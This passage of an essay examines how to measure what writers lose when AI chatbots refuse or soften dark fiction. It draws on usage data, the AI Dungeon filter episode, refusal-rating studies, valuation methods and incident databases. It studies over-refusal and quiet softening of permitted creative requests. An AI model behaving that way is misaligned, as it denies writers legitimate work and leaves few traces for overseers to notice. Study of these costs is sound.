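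Token counts also overstate how much is written in long conversations, because an app usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. In a conversation of 100 exchanges, each adding 200 tokens, the user and model write 20,000 tokens in total. If the app resends everything each time, the model processes about a million. One role-player can therefore account for more tokens than dozens of people who each ask for a short story.

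### A sacrifice or a bargain?

Role-players might choose open-weight models simply because they are cheap. On average, OpenRouter's customers paid $1.94 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.39 for a version of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model. Someone who used a million tokens a day would pay about $58 a month for Claude and $12 for DeepSeek. The revealed-preference argument depends on people paying more to avoid refusals, but this person would save about $46 a month by choosing DeepSeek.

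Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less than American systems, according to Justin Summerville, one of the study's authors, in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Across models, the study found that a 10% lower price corresponded to only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But that comparison mixes programmers who need the best model with hobbyists who don't, and Aubakirova and colleagues describe hobbyists as very sensitive to price.

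The use of xAI's models also changed when the company made one free through some consumer apps. For most of the period, programming often made up more than 80% of their use. In late November 2025, role-play and other uses grew noticeably, and the researchers suspect that the free access brought in people who weren't developers. So at least some role-players will apparently use a closed model when it's free.

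Users who switch models to avoid softening may not even lose quality. In the villain benchmark by Yi and colleagues, DeepSeek and two other open-weight models outscored every Claude model, so a role-player who moves from Claude to DeepSeek may get a better villain for less money. That move fits the idea that softening matters to users, but it can't show how much they would give up to avoid it if the new model is both better and cheaper.

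### Newer figures

OpenRouter has grown so much that the 2025 shares may no longer hold. It processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, about twice as many as in the whole 2025 study, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超*, 一色, the editor of a Japanese site for programmers, argues that this growth is too large to come only from people typing into chat windows and that much of it probably comes from programs that call models automatically.

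OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* suggest role-play has become a much smaller part of the traffic. In May 2026, the 18 apps on the list had used about 63 billion tokens, half of them through Janitor AI, a site where people create characters and chat with them. OpenRouter was then handling about 25 trillion tokens a week. The rankings don't give the period they cover, but even if it was a single day, these apps accounted for less than 2% of the traffic. Some role-players use apps that aren't on the list, so role-play's true share must be higher.

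A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less role-play, because programming and automated tasks may have grown faster. The rankings also don't separate open from closed models, and SillyTavern, the second-largest app, can connect to either.

OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* appears to rank models by all the tokens they process, so a model that is popular with programmers can lead the list. This makes the ranking less useful than its title suggests. In November 2026, its top ten included two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

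OpenRouter is also only part of the market. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenRouter's data excludes models that people run on their own computers, and these people may have the strongest reasons to avoid filters.

### Counting uncensored models

Developers usually give open-weight models safety training, so most of these models aren't uncensored. Some, like Llama 2, have refused more harmless questions than GPT-4 did. OpenRouter's figures for open-weight models therefore can't be used as figures for uncensored ones.

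*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the company 10a Labs, found 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model.

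| Type of application | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | about 608 | 37% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 257 | 16% |
| Document processing | about 263 | 16% |
| Sexual or otherwise adult role-play | 76 | 4.6% |
| Adult storytelling | 16 | 1.0% |
| Everything else | about 423 | 26% |

Together, the role-play and storytelling applications make up only 5.6% of the total. People can write fiction with a general chatbot too, so the true share of creative use could be much higher. The survey reports no separate category for fiction that is dark but not sexual, so an application for writing stories about unrepentant husbands would probably be classified as a general chatbot.

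The survey classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both good and bad purposes. The malicious group includes tools for hacking and fraud, but its definition also covers content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. A strict reader could apply that to an app for violent or explicit stories. GPT-5 classified the applications, and the researchers didn't check its accuracy against human judgments.

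These numbers measure supply, which can grow without any change in what writers want. Before November 2025, people uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month. After someone released a tool that automated most of the work, the rate rose to about 338. Demand for fiction is unlikely to have almost quadrupled at the same time. Hobbyists also duplicate each other's work. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them converts so many models of all kinds that uncensored ones are only 6% of its output.

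Download figures would be a better measure of demand, but they don't show how many people use a model either. One writer may download a model in three formats and delete them all the same evening, and an app that serves 10,000 people can download it just once.

The adult role-play and storytelling projects averaged 3.7 GitHub stars, compared with about 7 across all 1,643 applications. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow, so many of these projects may have hardly any users besides their creators. But most novelists don't use GitHub, so star counts may not reflect their interest.

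Even a confirmed user of an uncensored model may have chosen it for some reason other than avoiding refusals. About 41% of the uncensored models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for many laptops. Someone who gives up a leading chatbot for one of these loses real quality, but it may be the best model available to someone who needs to write on a plane or whose contract forbids sending a manuscript to another company. An ordinary open-weight model would also serve these people, so their choice of an uncensored version is slightly better evidence that they want to avoid refusals than their choice to work offline. Still, they give up little extra by choosing the uncensored version, so the choice sets only a low minimum on how much they value avoiding refusals.

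### AI Dungeon's filter

A sudden filter change is more informative than a count because researchers can compare what users did before and after it. The best-known case is AI Dungeon, a text game in which a language model continues the player's story. Latitude, its developer, launched the game in late 2019, and it had more than a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. Latitude later switched to OpenAI's GPT-3, which produced far better writing. One longtime player called the improvement "heavenly", according to a Wired report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. This player belonged to a group that used the game as a writing tool for adult themes and deleted the suggestions they didn't want.

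In 2021, OpenAI's monitoring found that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were getting it to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and Latitude introduced a filter that April. Some players said the game had also produced sexual content they hadn't asked for, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*.

The filter also blocked innocent stories, such as TechSpot's example of a player who turns on an "8-year-old laptop". Players also learned that moderators could read stories they had thought were private. VICE quotes Latitude admitting that it hadn't told players about the test in advance. The game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

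Some players left for rival services such as NovelAI and HoloAI, or for KoboldAI, which people can run on their own computers. Latitude declined to tell Wired how many adventures contained sexual content, and the accounts of the episode don't include the number of players who left.

Even an exact count of the players who left would be hard to interpret. A player could have left because the filter blocked a harmless mention of a laptop, because a stranger had read her story, because she feared losing her account, or because she wanted sexual stories about children. Only the first reason is clearly an expressive cost. Fear of moderators would also have an expressive cost if it led players to censor themselves, but a player who simply dislikes being read is objecting to a loss of privacy. Almost nobody would count the blocked sexual stories about children as a loss. Screen Rant later judged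 that wrongful flags seemed to be the exception. If so, the loss of privacy may have driven away more players than wrongful flags did.

In August 2021, Latitude announced that requests caught by OpenAI's filter would go to its own models instead. Players would meet fewer wrongful blocks, but those requests would take longer. This gave players something close to the choice that the revealed-preference argument requires, since they could continue a scene on a slower model or reword it and keep GPT-3. Latitude's records of what players did next could have shown how many accepted the delay, though the rerouting was automatic and some may not have noticed it. According to TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, most of the filter was removed in October 2021. A large return of players soon afterward would have been good evidence that the filter had driven them away, but again the published accounts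 have no figures.

### Paying for fewer limits

Some companies now sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai offers mainstream models alongside its own uncensored ones, including one for role-play. Garcia and colleagues report that the role-play model costs $0.50 per million input tokens, compared with $0.20 for the general uncensored model. This price difference doesn't measure the value of avoiding refusals, because both models are uncensored.

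The price comparison with mainstream models depends on which one the writer would otherwise use. In November 2026, OpenRouter charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Input for Venice's role-play model cost five times as much as for GPT-6 Luna but an eighth as much as for Claude Opus 5.5. A writer's move from GPT-6 Luna to the role-play model could therefore show that she was willing to pay more to avoid refusals, provided she didn't prefer the role-play model's writing anyway.

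A listed price also shows only that the role-play model is for sale. To learn about demand, researchers would need to know how many people buy it and keep paying for it. NovelAI's subscribers would be worth studying for the same reason, since they face so little moderation that they have little reason to complain about it.

### Following the same writers

A stronger test would follow the same people before and after a filter change. Suppose that a fiction service tightens its filter on June 1. Researchers sort its writers by whether their stories from April would have triggered the new filter, then compare how many in each group leave. The figures here are invented:

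| Writers' earlier stories | Left in May | Left in June | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter would have blocked some | 5% | 13% | 8 points |
| New filter would have blocked none | 4% | 7% | 3 points |

Both groups saw the same prices and news about the service, so the 3-point rise in the second group is an estimate of how many would have left anyway. The filter would account for the other 5 points. This assumes news about privacy affects the two groups equally, which is doubtful because people who write sexual stories may worry more about strangers reading them. The service could avoid the problem by introducing the filter for a random half of its writers, with the same privacy rules for everyone.

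The researchers would then ask the people who left to share what they wrote next. The departures would be good evidence of creative demand if most people had continued their blocked novels and stories on a weaker model, but evidence of a different demand if most had moved to a sexual chat service. As a second check, the researchers would later loosen the filter again and count how many people returned.

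OpenRouter could run a similar test without changing any filter, because the same customer can send a prompt to one model and then to another. With customers' permission, it could look for requests for fiction that a closed model refused and that the same person sent to an open-weight model within a few minutes. People also try a second model when the first answer is dull, so the researchers would need to compare this with how often people switch after an ordinary reply. To exclude people who switched to save money, they would count only switches to a model that cost at least as much. Any extra money customers spent would count toward a lower bound on the cost of refusals, though probably a small one, since they would already have an account and could switch in a few clicks. The results would not include writers who gave up after the first refusal.

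## Can a lost story be given a value?

A writer who moves to a weaker model shows that refusals cost her something, but her move sets only a minimum and covers only her own loss. To value everything that refusals prevent, researchers need to know four things about each one: whether the request was legitimate, what the model would have written, what the writer did instead, and who would have benefited. Here is an invented example:

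| Step | Requests |
|---|---|
| The model refused a request for fiction | 1,000 |
| A sensible policy would have allowed it | 800 |
| The writer would have kept what the model wrote | 300 |
| The writer found no other way to get the scene | 60 |
| The scene would have reached readers | 3 |

The 240 writers who found another way to get their scenes written lost only time, a total of 80 hours if each needed 20 minutes. Of the 60 missing scenes, 57 mattered only to the people who asked for them. A company could estimate most of these figures from its logs and a follow-up survey, but it still wouldn't know what the 60 scenes were worth.

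In principle, the loss from each refusal is the value of what the model would have written minus the value of what the writer did instead, though both values are hard to find. If the model's chapter would have been worth 10 to a novelist and her own version is worth 8, she loses 2, plus any extra time she spent writing it.

### Ratings after a refusal

The simplest method is to ask users how they liked the reply. On the website Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a program to find refusals in almost 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no current data, won 16% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When an ethical refusal faced an ordinary reply, it won 4% of the time.

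OpenAI's moderation service didn't flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. These included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the service had flagged the prompt (refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% when it hadn't).

These votes show that people dislike refusals, but not how much they lost. Ratings also depend on how the model words its refusal, even though the novelist gets no chapter either way. Pasch found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the length of ethical refusals added 9 percentage points to their win rate. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

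A developer who relied on ratings might also replace refusals with softened stories. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that direct refusals drew the worst reactions and partial compliance drew the mildest.

AI judges can't replace the users here. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals much more favorably than people do.

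Researchers can also look at what users do after a refusal. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt from one person and answer the same prompt from another. Kireyev (2026) used this randomness in *RAW*. In one pair of conversations, two people asked the chatbot Vicuna to make a gangster's speech "a little more violent". The person it refused left, and the other continued.

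Kireyev compared many such cases, matching prompts by content and risk. He had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of people who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Without the matching, the effect would have looked much larger, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner anyway. For one model, matching reduced the gap from 21 points to 3.

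Leaving is an ambiguous sign, however, because the novelist might have given up on the chapter or decided to write it herself. Staying can also be a sign of frustration. In one group that seemed to stay more often after a refusal, 78% of the non-blank follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request. The method also can't be used if a model always refuses to write the husband's chapter, because there are then no answered requests to compare with.

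### What users would pay

Economists often measure something's value by the most someone would pay for it. To get honest answers, they can have each person name a maximum price and then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the person's maximum, the person buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, the person buys nothing and pays nothing.

If an unsoftened chapter is worth $6 to the novelist, her best bid is $6. If she bids $9 and the drawn price is $8, she overpays by $2. If she bids $4 and the price is $5, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off.

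Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, used this method with 117 people who rated texts by four leading models and then bid for access to the one they chose. The average bid was $6.70. Each extra point for style on a seven-point scale was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few people, the results are also compatible with a premium of about $1.80 a point.

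The experiment provides little evidence about fiction, since the texts were an economics lesson, an email to a manager and advice about a trip. The bids were also effectively hypothetical because nobody had to pay. Participants who found a text clear also tended to find it stylish, which made it hard to price style separately.

Even a perfect auction would measure income as well as desire. A writer who earns $700 a year from fiction may bid less for a scene than a wealthy hobbyist who cares less about it. The writer may also not know what a scene is worth to her until she has read it.

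A choice experiment estimates what people would pay without asking them directly. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary services that differ in price, prose quality and how often they soften a story, and ask which they would choose. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature affects the choices. If softening reduces a service's appeal by 0.4 and each extra dollar a month reduces it by 0.05, avoiding softening is worth $8 a month. The answers are still hypothetical, and they cover only the features the researchers included.

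In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) applied a similar statistical model to real votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, so weaker open models could compete for risky prompts. Some users apparently accept lower quality to avoid a refusal. But the votes, like the auction and the choice experiment, measure only what the user wants, and a novel can also matter to people who had no part in writing it.

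### A theater most people never visit

Noonan's *Valuing Arts and Culture* describes contingent valuation, a method economists use to value goods that benefit people who don't use them. Researchers ask a sample of people what they would pay for a change in the supply of a good. The method became common in environmental economics. People may value the Grand Canyon, for example, without ever planning to see it.

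Hansen (1997), in *The Willingness-to-Pay for the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen as a Public Good*, studied how much Danes valued their national theater. Only about 7% of Danes had visited in the past year, but the state covered more than 80% of the theater's budget. Interviewers asked 1,843 people how much they would pay in taxes each year to keep it going. The average answer was 154 kroner and the median was 60. Most people who never went to the theater were still willing to pay something for it.

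The total depends heavily on whether we use the median or the average. The median multiplied by the number of taxpayers is 270 million kroner a year, almost exactly the theater's subsidy of 266 million, while the average gives about 690 million. Hansen explains that the median fits a referendum, where the middle voter decides, and the average fits the question of whether the people who benefit could compensate those who lose.

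The answers also depended on what people knew. Interviewers told half the sample that the average taxpayer already paid 60 kroner. Among the people in this group who answered, 45% gave exactly that figure, and the group's average was 79, compared with 259 in the other half. More than half (641) of the 1,160 people who said the state spent too little on some form of culture also said they would not accept higher taxes to change that.

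Some critics doubt that such surveys measure the value of the good. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argue that people may be paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, whatever it is. Hansen replies that this isn't a problem for the Royal Theatre because everyone knows what the theatre is and it has no close substitute. A refused story isn't widely known and has close substitutes. If a survey asked people what they would pay so that chatbots could write unrepentant villains, many would probably state what artistic freedom in general is worth to them.

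Wiśniewska (2019) reports the economist Bruno Frey's objection that many cultural goods can't be treated as something to buy, even hypothetically. Throsby, in *Determining the value of cultural goods*, asks whether some of their value lies outside the economic model altogether. Defenders can cite a 1993 panel, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, that examined the method. According to *Contingent Valuation Studies in the Arts and Culture*, an annotated bibliography, the panel warned of the risks but concluded that well-designed surveys can provide important information.

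Choosing how to word the question also involves judging what people are owed. Hansen says the correct measure of the loss from closing the theater is the smallest compensation people would accept, but she asked what they would pay because surveys about compensation had often given poor results. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. So the novelist's loss will look larger if researchers assume she was entitled to the chapter than if they assume she would have had to buy it.

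### She could write it herself

A skeptic can accept that the chapter is valuable and still think the refusal did very little harm. The novelist can write the scene unaided or send the same prompt to another model. If either takes her ten minutes and the result is as good, she has lost ten minutes, however good the chapter is.

The possibility of substitution is a strong objection to any estimate that counts the full value of each refused story. It applies to readers too, since they read another novel if one never appears. If the missing novel would have been worth 10 to a reader and its replacement is worth 9, the reader loses 1.

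But another model helps only if its rules are different. Suppose three chatbots each refuse 20% of dark scenes. A writer who tries all three will fail 0.8% of the time if their refusals are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they all refuse the same scenes. The open models that Kireyev and Vitorino studied are an alternative because they follow looser rules, and a law that imposed one policy on every model would remove that advantage. A writer also may not look for another model if the first one softens her story and she doesn't notice.

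In role-play, writing the scene alone is no substitute, because the player wants another character to answer and surprise her, and if she writes both parts she knows what is coming. The usage data suggests that many role-players have found another model that can take over the character, but a player who switches may have to rebuild months of shared history.

For some disabled writers, the difference is mostly effort. Someone who types 40 words a minute can type a 1,500-word scene in about 38 minutes, while someone typing five words a minute needs five hours. But disability alone doesn't show that a writer depends on a model. Most of the queer and disabled writers in the survey by Lamb and colleagues had a very negative view of generative AI.

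A writer working in a second language may know exactly what the husband would do but not how he would joke about the neighbors in English. She could write the chapter in her first language and ask a model to translate it, which OpenAI's rules allow even for sensitive text. That works better once the chapter is finished than while she is still working out how he talks.

These are reasons to expect larger losses, but they don't measure those losses. Kireyev's study can't measure them either, because it left out conversations that didn't begin in English and didn't separate users by disability or first language. A direct test would follow all these groups after a refusal and compare how many scenes each group dropped.

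### One story in a thousand

Even if researchers could value each lost story correctly, an average might mislead them. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 requests and, after allowing for substitutes, 999 of the missing stories are worth 1 unit each and one is worth 10,000. The total is 10,999, so the average is about 11, although no story is worth close to that.

Now suppose researchers value a random sample of 50. They have a 95% chance of missing the valuable story:

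| Sample of 50 | Chance | Average in sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the valuable story | 95% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Includes it | 5% | about 201 | about 201,000 |

The first estimate is about a tenth of the true total, and the second is 18 times too high. In the usual case, where the sample misses the valuable story, all 50 stories would have the same value. The standard margin of error would then be zero, so researchers would have no warning that their estimate was wrong. To have a 95% chance of including the valuable story, they would need to sample 950 of the 1,000.

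A few high answers can skew real valuations too, though less extremely. When Hansen removed the 20 highest answers from about 1,400, the average fell from 154 kroner to 111.

If researchers knew the valuable request would come from one of 100 professional writers, they could examine those 100 requests in full and sample the rest. But nobody can reliably identify a great novel from its first prompt, and a search limited to professionals would miss an unknown writer's first book.

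Here too, the skeptic can reasonably reply that a writer with an exceptional story may be especially determined to finish it. Suppose the story would be worth 10,000 but its author has a 90% chance of writing it just as well without the model. The expected loss from that refusal is then 1,000, and the average loss over all 1,000 requests falls from 11 to about 2. The expressive cost may therefore depend less on the number of refusals than on how a few writers with exceptional stories respond to them.

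### Do art and harm share a scale?

To weigh lost stories against prevented harms, we also have to be able to compare them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

Suppose a committee has to choose between a policy that allows the husband's chapter and one that blocks it and spares a few readers real distress. The members think neither policy is better. If the two were equal, any small improvement to the chapter, such as a sharper joke about the neighbors, should settle the matter. It probably wouldn't, so the policies weren't equal. Raz thinks that the options in such cases can't be compared and that either choice is rationally permissible.

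Raz also argues that refusing to put a price on something can be part of valuing it. On his view, someone who would trade a friend for money doesn't really have a friend. Researchers who use contingent valuation often discard "protest" answers of zero from people who object to pricing the good, but if Raz is right, some of those people are describing their values accurately.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, agrees that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equal to it, but denies that this makes the two incomparable. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she says they can be "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. We can imagine a line of sculptors from the hopeless one up to Michelangelo, each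 slightly better than the last, and it would be strange if one small step made comparison with Mozart impossible.

On Chang's view, we can say that a great novel outweighs a moment's annoyance, or that a working recipe for nerve gas outweighs a limerick, without a unit that measures both. But we can't add up 1,000 such judgments to get a total, the way the example with one valuable story did.

Kaszynska, in *Teaching cultural economics*, discusses the worry that decision-makers who use cost-benefit analysis will leave culture out if it has no number attached. Researchers could reduce that risk by reporting the losses from refusals in several units, such as hours spent, scenes dropped and readers' judgments of quality. If two policies prevented the same harms but one caused greater losses on every measure, that policy would be worse even without a common scale. Harder cases require a decision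 rule in addition to these figures.

### Whose words are they?

The value of a lost story may also depend on whether it would have been the writer's own expression. If the novelist sends a one-line prompt and leaves every sentence to the model, a refusal seems closer to a library not having a book than to silencing her.

In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) discusses the philosopher Sarah Fisher's argument that people who prompt a model don't control its output enough to be its sole authors, because the model makes many of the detailed choices. Fisher concludes that such text lacks the expressive value of human writing, except when a user adopts it as their own, for example by pasting it into a post. The text's value as speech then comes from the user's autonomy.

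Brown points out that this exception could leave the rule with almost no cases to cover, since posting almost anything might count as adopting it. For fiction, it seems more natural to treat authorship as a matter of degree. A novelist who rejects 20 versions of the husband's voice, chooses one and rewrites half of it has made many of the choices that matter. The graduate students who wrote with GPT-3.5 often did something similar when they rewrote the model's drafts.

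A refusal also prevents text that the writer might have made her own by choosing and rewriting it. If we count only text that already belongs to a user, we leave out this part of the loss.

A user can also lose something as a reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that limits on speech need justification if people want to hear it, even when the speaker has no rights. As Brown explains, Sunstein relies on a 1972 US Supreme Court case about Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist who was denied a visa to speak at a university. The justices upheld the denial but recognized that Americans who wanted to hear him had an interest in the case.

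These arguments mainly concern governments. A company that declines to write the chapter generally isn't violating the novelist's legal right to free speech, and its choice of what its chatbot will write may count as protected expression. But people can lose something valuable even if they had no right to it. In role-play, the user reads and writes the same story, so a refusal can deprive them of something both as a reader and as a writer.

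## Why are expressive costs harder to count than harms?

Expressive costs are harder to count than harms partly because they leave less evidence. If a role-play character spends a week urging a lonely teenager to hurt himself and he does, the conversation is still in his account and probably in the company's logs, and his parents can show it to a doctor, a reporter or a court. When a chatbot refuses to help with a novelist's chapter about an abusive husband, the only record is her prompt and the refusal, and if she expects a refusal and never sends the prompt, there is no record at all.

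| Possible evidence | Harmful reply | Refused story | Softened story | Story never requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The reply | A refusal message | A milder story | None |
| Company log | Prompt and reply | Prompt and refusal | An apparently successful answer | None |
| Someone who knows | Often the victim or a relative | The writer | The writer, if she notices | The writer, if she remembers |
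| News report or lawsuit | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Almost never |

The teenager's case is about as visible as a harm from fiction can be, and other harms leave far less evidence.

### The chapter nobody can read

Researchers investigating a harm start with something that happened and ask whether it would have happened without the chatbot, but to value the writing that a refusal prevented, they have to imagine it first.

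The French economist Frédéric Bastiat described a similar problem in his 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. A boy breaks a shopkeeper's window, and everyone can see that the glazier earns six francs for replacing it. Nobody sees what the shopkeeper would otherwise have bought, perhaps a pair of shoes or a book. A company that refuses the husband's chapter is in much the same position as the onlookers. It knows that its chatbot didn't write a cruel scene, but it doesn't know what the scene would have been like.

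The loss is easier to measure in Bastiat's example, though. The shopkeeper spent six francs on glass, so he certainly gave up something else that cost six francs. The chapter the novelist was refused help with might have been brilliant or useless, and she may have written it anyway.

The harm that a refusal prevents is also unseen. If a man asks for a threatening "story" about his real ex-wife and gives up when the model declines, nobody learns what he would have done with it. Art can also be what people do see. In the chapter on theaters and the fine arts in *Essays on Political Economy*, Bastiat argued against state subsidies because people see the plays but not what taxpayers would have done with the money.

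### Five minutes each

Suppose a clumsy filter wastes five minutes for each of 200,000 writers. Together they lose about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. A single person who lost that much time to a software fault would have a strong reason to sue, but each of these writers has little reason even to complain, since writing the complaint could take longer than five minutes.

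The total time lost is hard to interpret. Most people would think it far worse to take eight years from one person than five minutes from each of 200,000. Adding up the minutes could therefore exaggerate the loss, but ignoring them would miss it altogether. Losses to readers are even harder to count, because no reader can point to a book they missed.

### Requests that change before anyone sends them

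Lawyers have long worried about *chilling effects*, in which fear of punishment deters people from saying something lawful. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel rule that made critics of public officials prove the truth of every factual claim or risk enormous damages. Justice William Brennan wrote that such critics might withhold even true statements because they doubted they could prove them in court.

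In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, Schauer (1978) explained this silence as a response to risk. Even a writer who knows her article is lawful has to consider that a court might rule wrongly. Suppose publishing it is worth 10 to her, but there is a 5% chance that she would wrongly lose a case and 300 with it. Her expected loss is 15, so she doesn't publish. Schauer distinguished this from the benign deterrence of people whose speech is unlawful. Similarly, with chatbots, nothing worthwhile is lost when someone who wanted bomb instructions disguised as a thriller decides not to ask, but the novelist's silence is a real loss. Neither decision leaves a record, so a company can't tell how much of each its policy causes.

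But the penalties are very different. The novelist loses a few seconds when a prompt is refused, whereas a libel judgment could ruin a newspaper. Only the threat of losing her account is at all similar. The state's role is another difference, since in American law Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect as government action that indirectly deters a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights. The novelist can still write and publish her chapter without the chatbot, while a libel law would apply to it however she wrote it.

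Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that Schauer's theory is also wrong about how people behave. He cites research showing that people often don't weigh costs and benefits before acting and rarely know what the law says. In his view, people mostly conform to what they think is the social norm, so a chilling effect changes what they say as well as silencing them.

This account fits the novelist better if she gives the husband a conscience before typing her prompt. She then gets the remorseful husband she asked for, and the company logs a successful request. If many writers did this, the company might conclude from its logs that they wanted gentler villains.

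Softening that writers don't notice has a similar effect on the data. A writer who never sees the harsher version may rate the milder one highly, and the company may then treat her rating as evidence that its model writes good villains.

Researchers can study a chilling effect when they know whom to ask. Renas, Hartmann and Walker, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*, examined whether defamation liability standards affect newspapers. Newspapers are easy to find, and their editors know which stories they dropped. Chatbot users who dropped a story idea are scattered among millions of others, and many will have forgotten the idea.

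### What incident databases accept

Several organizations collect or classify reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database is a public archive to which anyone can submit a report. Its current guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as a specific event in which an AI system plays an important part in causing harm or nearly causing it. The harm can be psychological or financial, or can involve civil liberties. The system can contribute by failing to do something, so a refusal could in principle qualify.

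In practice, most refusals would fail the test, because the harm has to go beyond ordinary inconvenience. Atherton and McGregor say that a product's failure to answer isn't enough by itself. Even thousands of reports that a chatbot is down don't make an incident unless the outage has serious consequences.

Reports of hazards or recurring concerns without a specific harmful event go into a separate category, called issues. Here is how the rules would probably apply to some invented cases:

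| Case | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses the husband's chapter | Not included |
| A company wrongly suspends the novelist's account | Possibly an incident |
| A study finds that a filter blocks more stories about one religion | Issue |
| A role-play character urges a user to injure himself, and he does | Incident |
| A survey finds that heavy role-players are lonelier than other people | Issue |

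The DALL-E user who waited five months to recover a banned account might have qualified, because Atherton and McGregor list unjustified account suspensions among the harms that can count. Complaints about filters can also enter the archive through reports about other subjects, such as Wired's article on AI Dungeon.

The emphasis on events is deliberate. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called the database's short definition "eventy" because a risk has to become an event before it counts. Recording every refusal would also be impractical. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed a collection of just over 750 incidents. The company's model in the earlier invented example refused 10,000 creative requests a day, about 13 times that total.

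Other systems for classifying harm have a similar gap. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes actual from potential harm and divides actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters. A good story that goes unwritten because of a refusal has no obvious place on that scale. The framework from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes unequal treatment and civil rights violations, so it might cover a filter that blocked one group's stories. Researchers can also add categories to it. A tracker from MIT classifies the severity and causes of harms, but it uses the AI Incident Database's reports, so it misses whatever that database leaves out.

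None of these systems has over-refusal as a main category. A refusal generally counts only if it causes some other recognized harm. Benchmarks record only the over-refusals that researchers provoke, and companies keep most of their users' complaints private.

### The medicine that arrives late

Economists who study drug approval describe a similar imbalance. A regulator can err by approving a dangerous drug or by delaying a good one. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and doctors could see the injuries. If a regulator delays a good heart drug for two years, some patients die of heart disease, as patients did before the drug existed, and their death certificates don't mention the delay.

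The deaths caused by delaying a drug are easier to estimate than the value of refused stories. If trials show that a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a two-year delay causes about 2,000 deaths. This calculation works because the same drug helps many people with the same disease. Each story is different, and no trial has measured what a refused one would have done for its readers.

Patients also know that they are ill, so they can organize. In the 1980s, Americans with AIDS campaigned for faster access to experimental drugs, which made the effects of delay much harder to ignore. Writers could also campaign against refusals, but they can't campaign against softening they haven't noticed.

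### When doing nothing seems better

Even if researchers could count creative losses accurately, people might give them less weight than harms. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting. In a well-known test by the psychologists Ritov and Baron, participants imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects can also kill. Participants say whether they would vaccinate their child if the vaccine killed 0 children in 10,000, then 1, and so on up to 10. A parent who refuses the vaccine when it kills 5 accepts twice the risk of death that vaccination would carry.

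Many people do refuse in such cases, according to *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, a study of information about vaccines. But the study found no sign that omission bias changed what people noticed or remembered. If the same is true of fiction, omission bias might explain why people give lost stories little weight, but not why they overlook them.

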